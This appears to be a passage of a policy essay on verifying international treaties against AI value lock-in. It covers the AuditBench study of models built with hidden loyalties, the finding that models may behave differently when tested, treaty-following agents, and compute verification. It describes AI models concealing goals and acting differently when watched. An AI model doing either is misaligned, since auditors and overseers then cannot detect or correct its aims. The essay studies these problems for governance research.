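Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors can find what a model conceals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours that it was unlikely to admit to, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and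 58 per cent of the time with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts.

Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some of them helped with the models easiest to audit, but even the best tools lost most of their advantage with the hardest models. The investigator reliably noticed habits that appear in everyday conversation, such as flattery. A secret loyalty is the sort of behaviour that a ban on lock-in would most need to catch, but it may affect a model's answers only in particular situations, which gives an auditor much less to notice.

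The odds of catching a real violator could be higher or lower than these percentages. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better, but a government with a lot at stake might put more effort into concealment than a research team building a public test. All 56 models had something to find, so the results do not show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one. Even a successful investigation could include nine wrong guesses. A false accusation between states can do great harm, as the invasion of Iraq showed.

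Auditors would face a different problem if a ruler locked in values openly. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting government systems, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. A model whose owner openly ordered it to enforce a constitution forever would meet that definition. Auditors would have to establish that a model's real aims matched its declared ones, and then decide whether the treaty allowed them.

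### Treaties that AI systems would keep

These checks could become much easier if people learn to read an AGI's aims from its internal workings. MacAskill argues that two countries could then, in principle, confirm that every police and military machine on both sides would uphold the same treaty. Each could rely on the machines instead of the other's leaders. He thinks both might want such a treaty, though not necessarily a permanent one, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

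*Treaty-Following AI* develops a more limited version, in which AI agents carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, consider plausible interpretations and estimate how likely the act was to breach the treaty. It would refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed. States might then need fewer intrusive inspections, because their agents would refuse to break the rules.

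The proposal addresses the danger, which earlier regimes did not face, that a government could replace its officials with AI agents loyal only to it. Human insiders exposed both the Soviet weapons programme and the false Soviet whaling records. Loyal AI agents would have no moral objection to an illegal order, little reason to fear prosecution and less inclination to talk to the press. They would therefore lower both the chance of detection (*p* in the earlier inequality) and the internal cost of a breach (*C*). Agents that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human officials provide.

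Present systems are not reliable enough for this. At a 2025 international law competition, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks but found their substantive analysis weak. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning may not be what produced their decisions. A clever agent might also decide that the treaty binds only states. Other governments would still have to verify that a state was using the same agents it had shown to inspectors. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that a breach inside a state's own networks could take much longer to have political consequences than, for example, a failure to deliver promised benefits.

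If researchers overcame all these difficulties, the machinery could itself lead to lock-in, since an institution that protects open deliberation may need much the same parts as one that fixes particular values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that much of the cost of a stable order may lie in setting up central enforcement and continuous checks on important AI systems. Once governments had paid for these to keep the peace for a few decades, it might be cheap to make the arrangement last hundreds of times longer.

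A safe procedure for amending such a treaty would be especially hard to design. If every military machine in two countries obeyed the treaty's text, a text that nobody could change would be locked in, and a small group that could change it would effectively command both armies. Dividing the power to amend among many parties makes it harder to capture but also harder to use, as the whaling moratorium shows. Agents that only refuse to take part in a breach are less dangerous than machines ordered to punish one, because people can still do for themselves what an agent wrongly refuses to do. That advantage would shrink as governments came to depend on AI for most of their work.

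### What adequate checking would require

MacAskill's version would open every police and military AI system to foreign examination. Governments have kept inspectors out of their biological laboratories for fifty years, and they probably guard these AI systems at least as closely. For large-scale computing alone, Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They believe each could eventually provide meaningful evidence independently. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers improve them substantially.

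Restrictions on research would intrude further into people's lives. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international halt to dangerous AI research, led by the United States and China. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the website If Anyone Builds It offers as an illustration, has a similar aim. Under its Article IX, each country would have an agency to track researchers working near the forbidden subjects and penalise those who did forbidden work.

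Both proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, not lock-in, but a ban on building permanent loyalties into AI would probably require similar knowledge of who was working on what. An agency that knew this would also know which experts could best obstruct any attempt at lock-in by its own government.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification could concentrate power, and they propose limits on inspectors. Inspectors would examine only large-scale computing. They would use technology that can confirm a declaration without exposing the model, data or code behind it, and the devices they installed would be extensively vetted. Some of those devices might also be able to enforce the rules, perhaps by disabling chips, and several parties would have to approve any such use.

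The first of these limits would leave small changes to a model's values unexamined. The approval requirement could give the suspected state a veto, like that of the Security Council's permanent members, if it were one of the parties that had to agree. The chemical weapons treaty avoids such a veto over surprise inspections, but states are unlikely to accept the same arrangement for a switch that could disable their armed forces.
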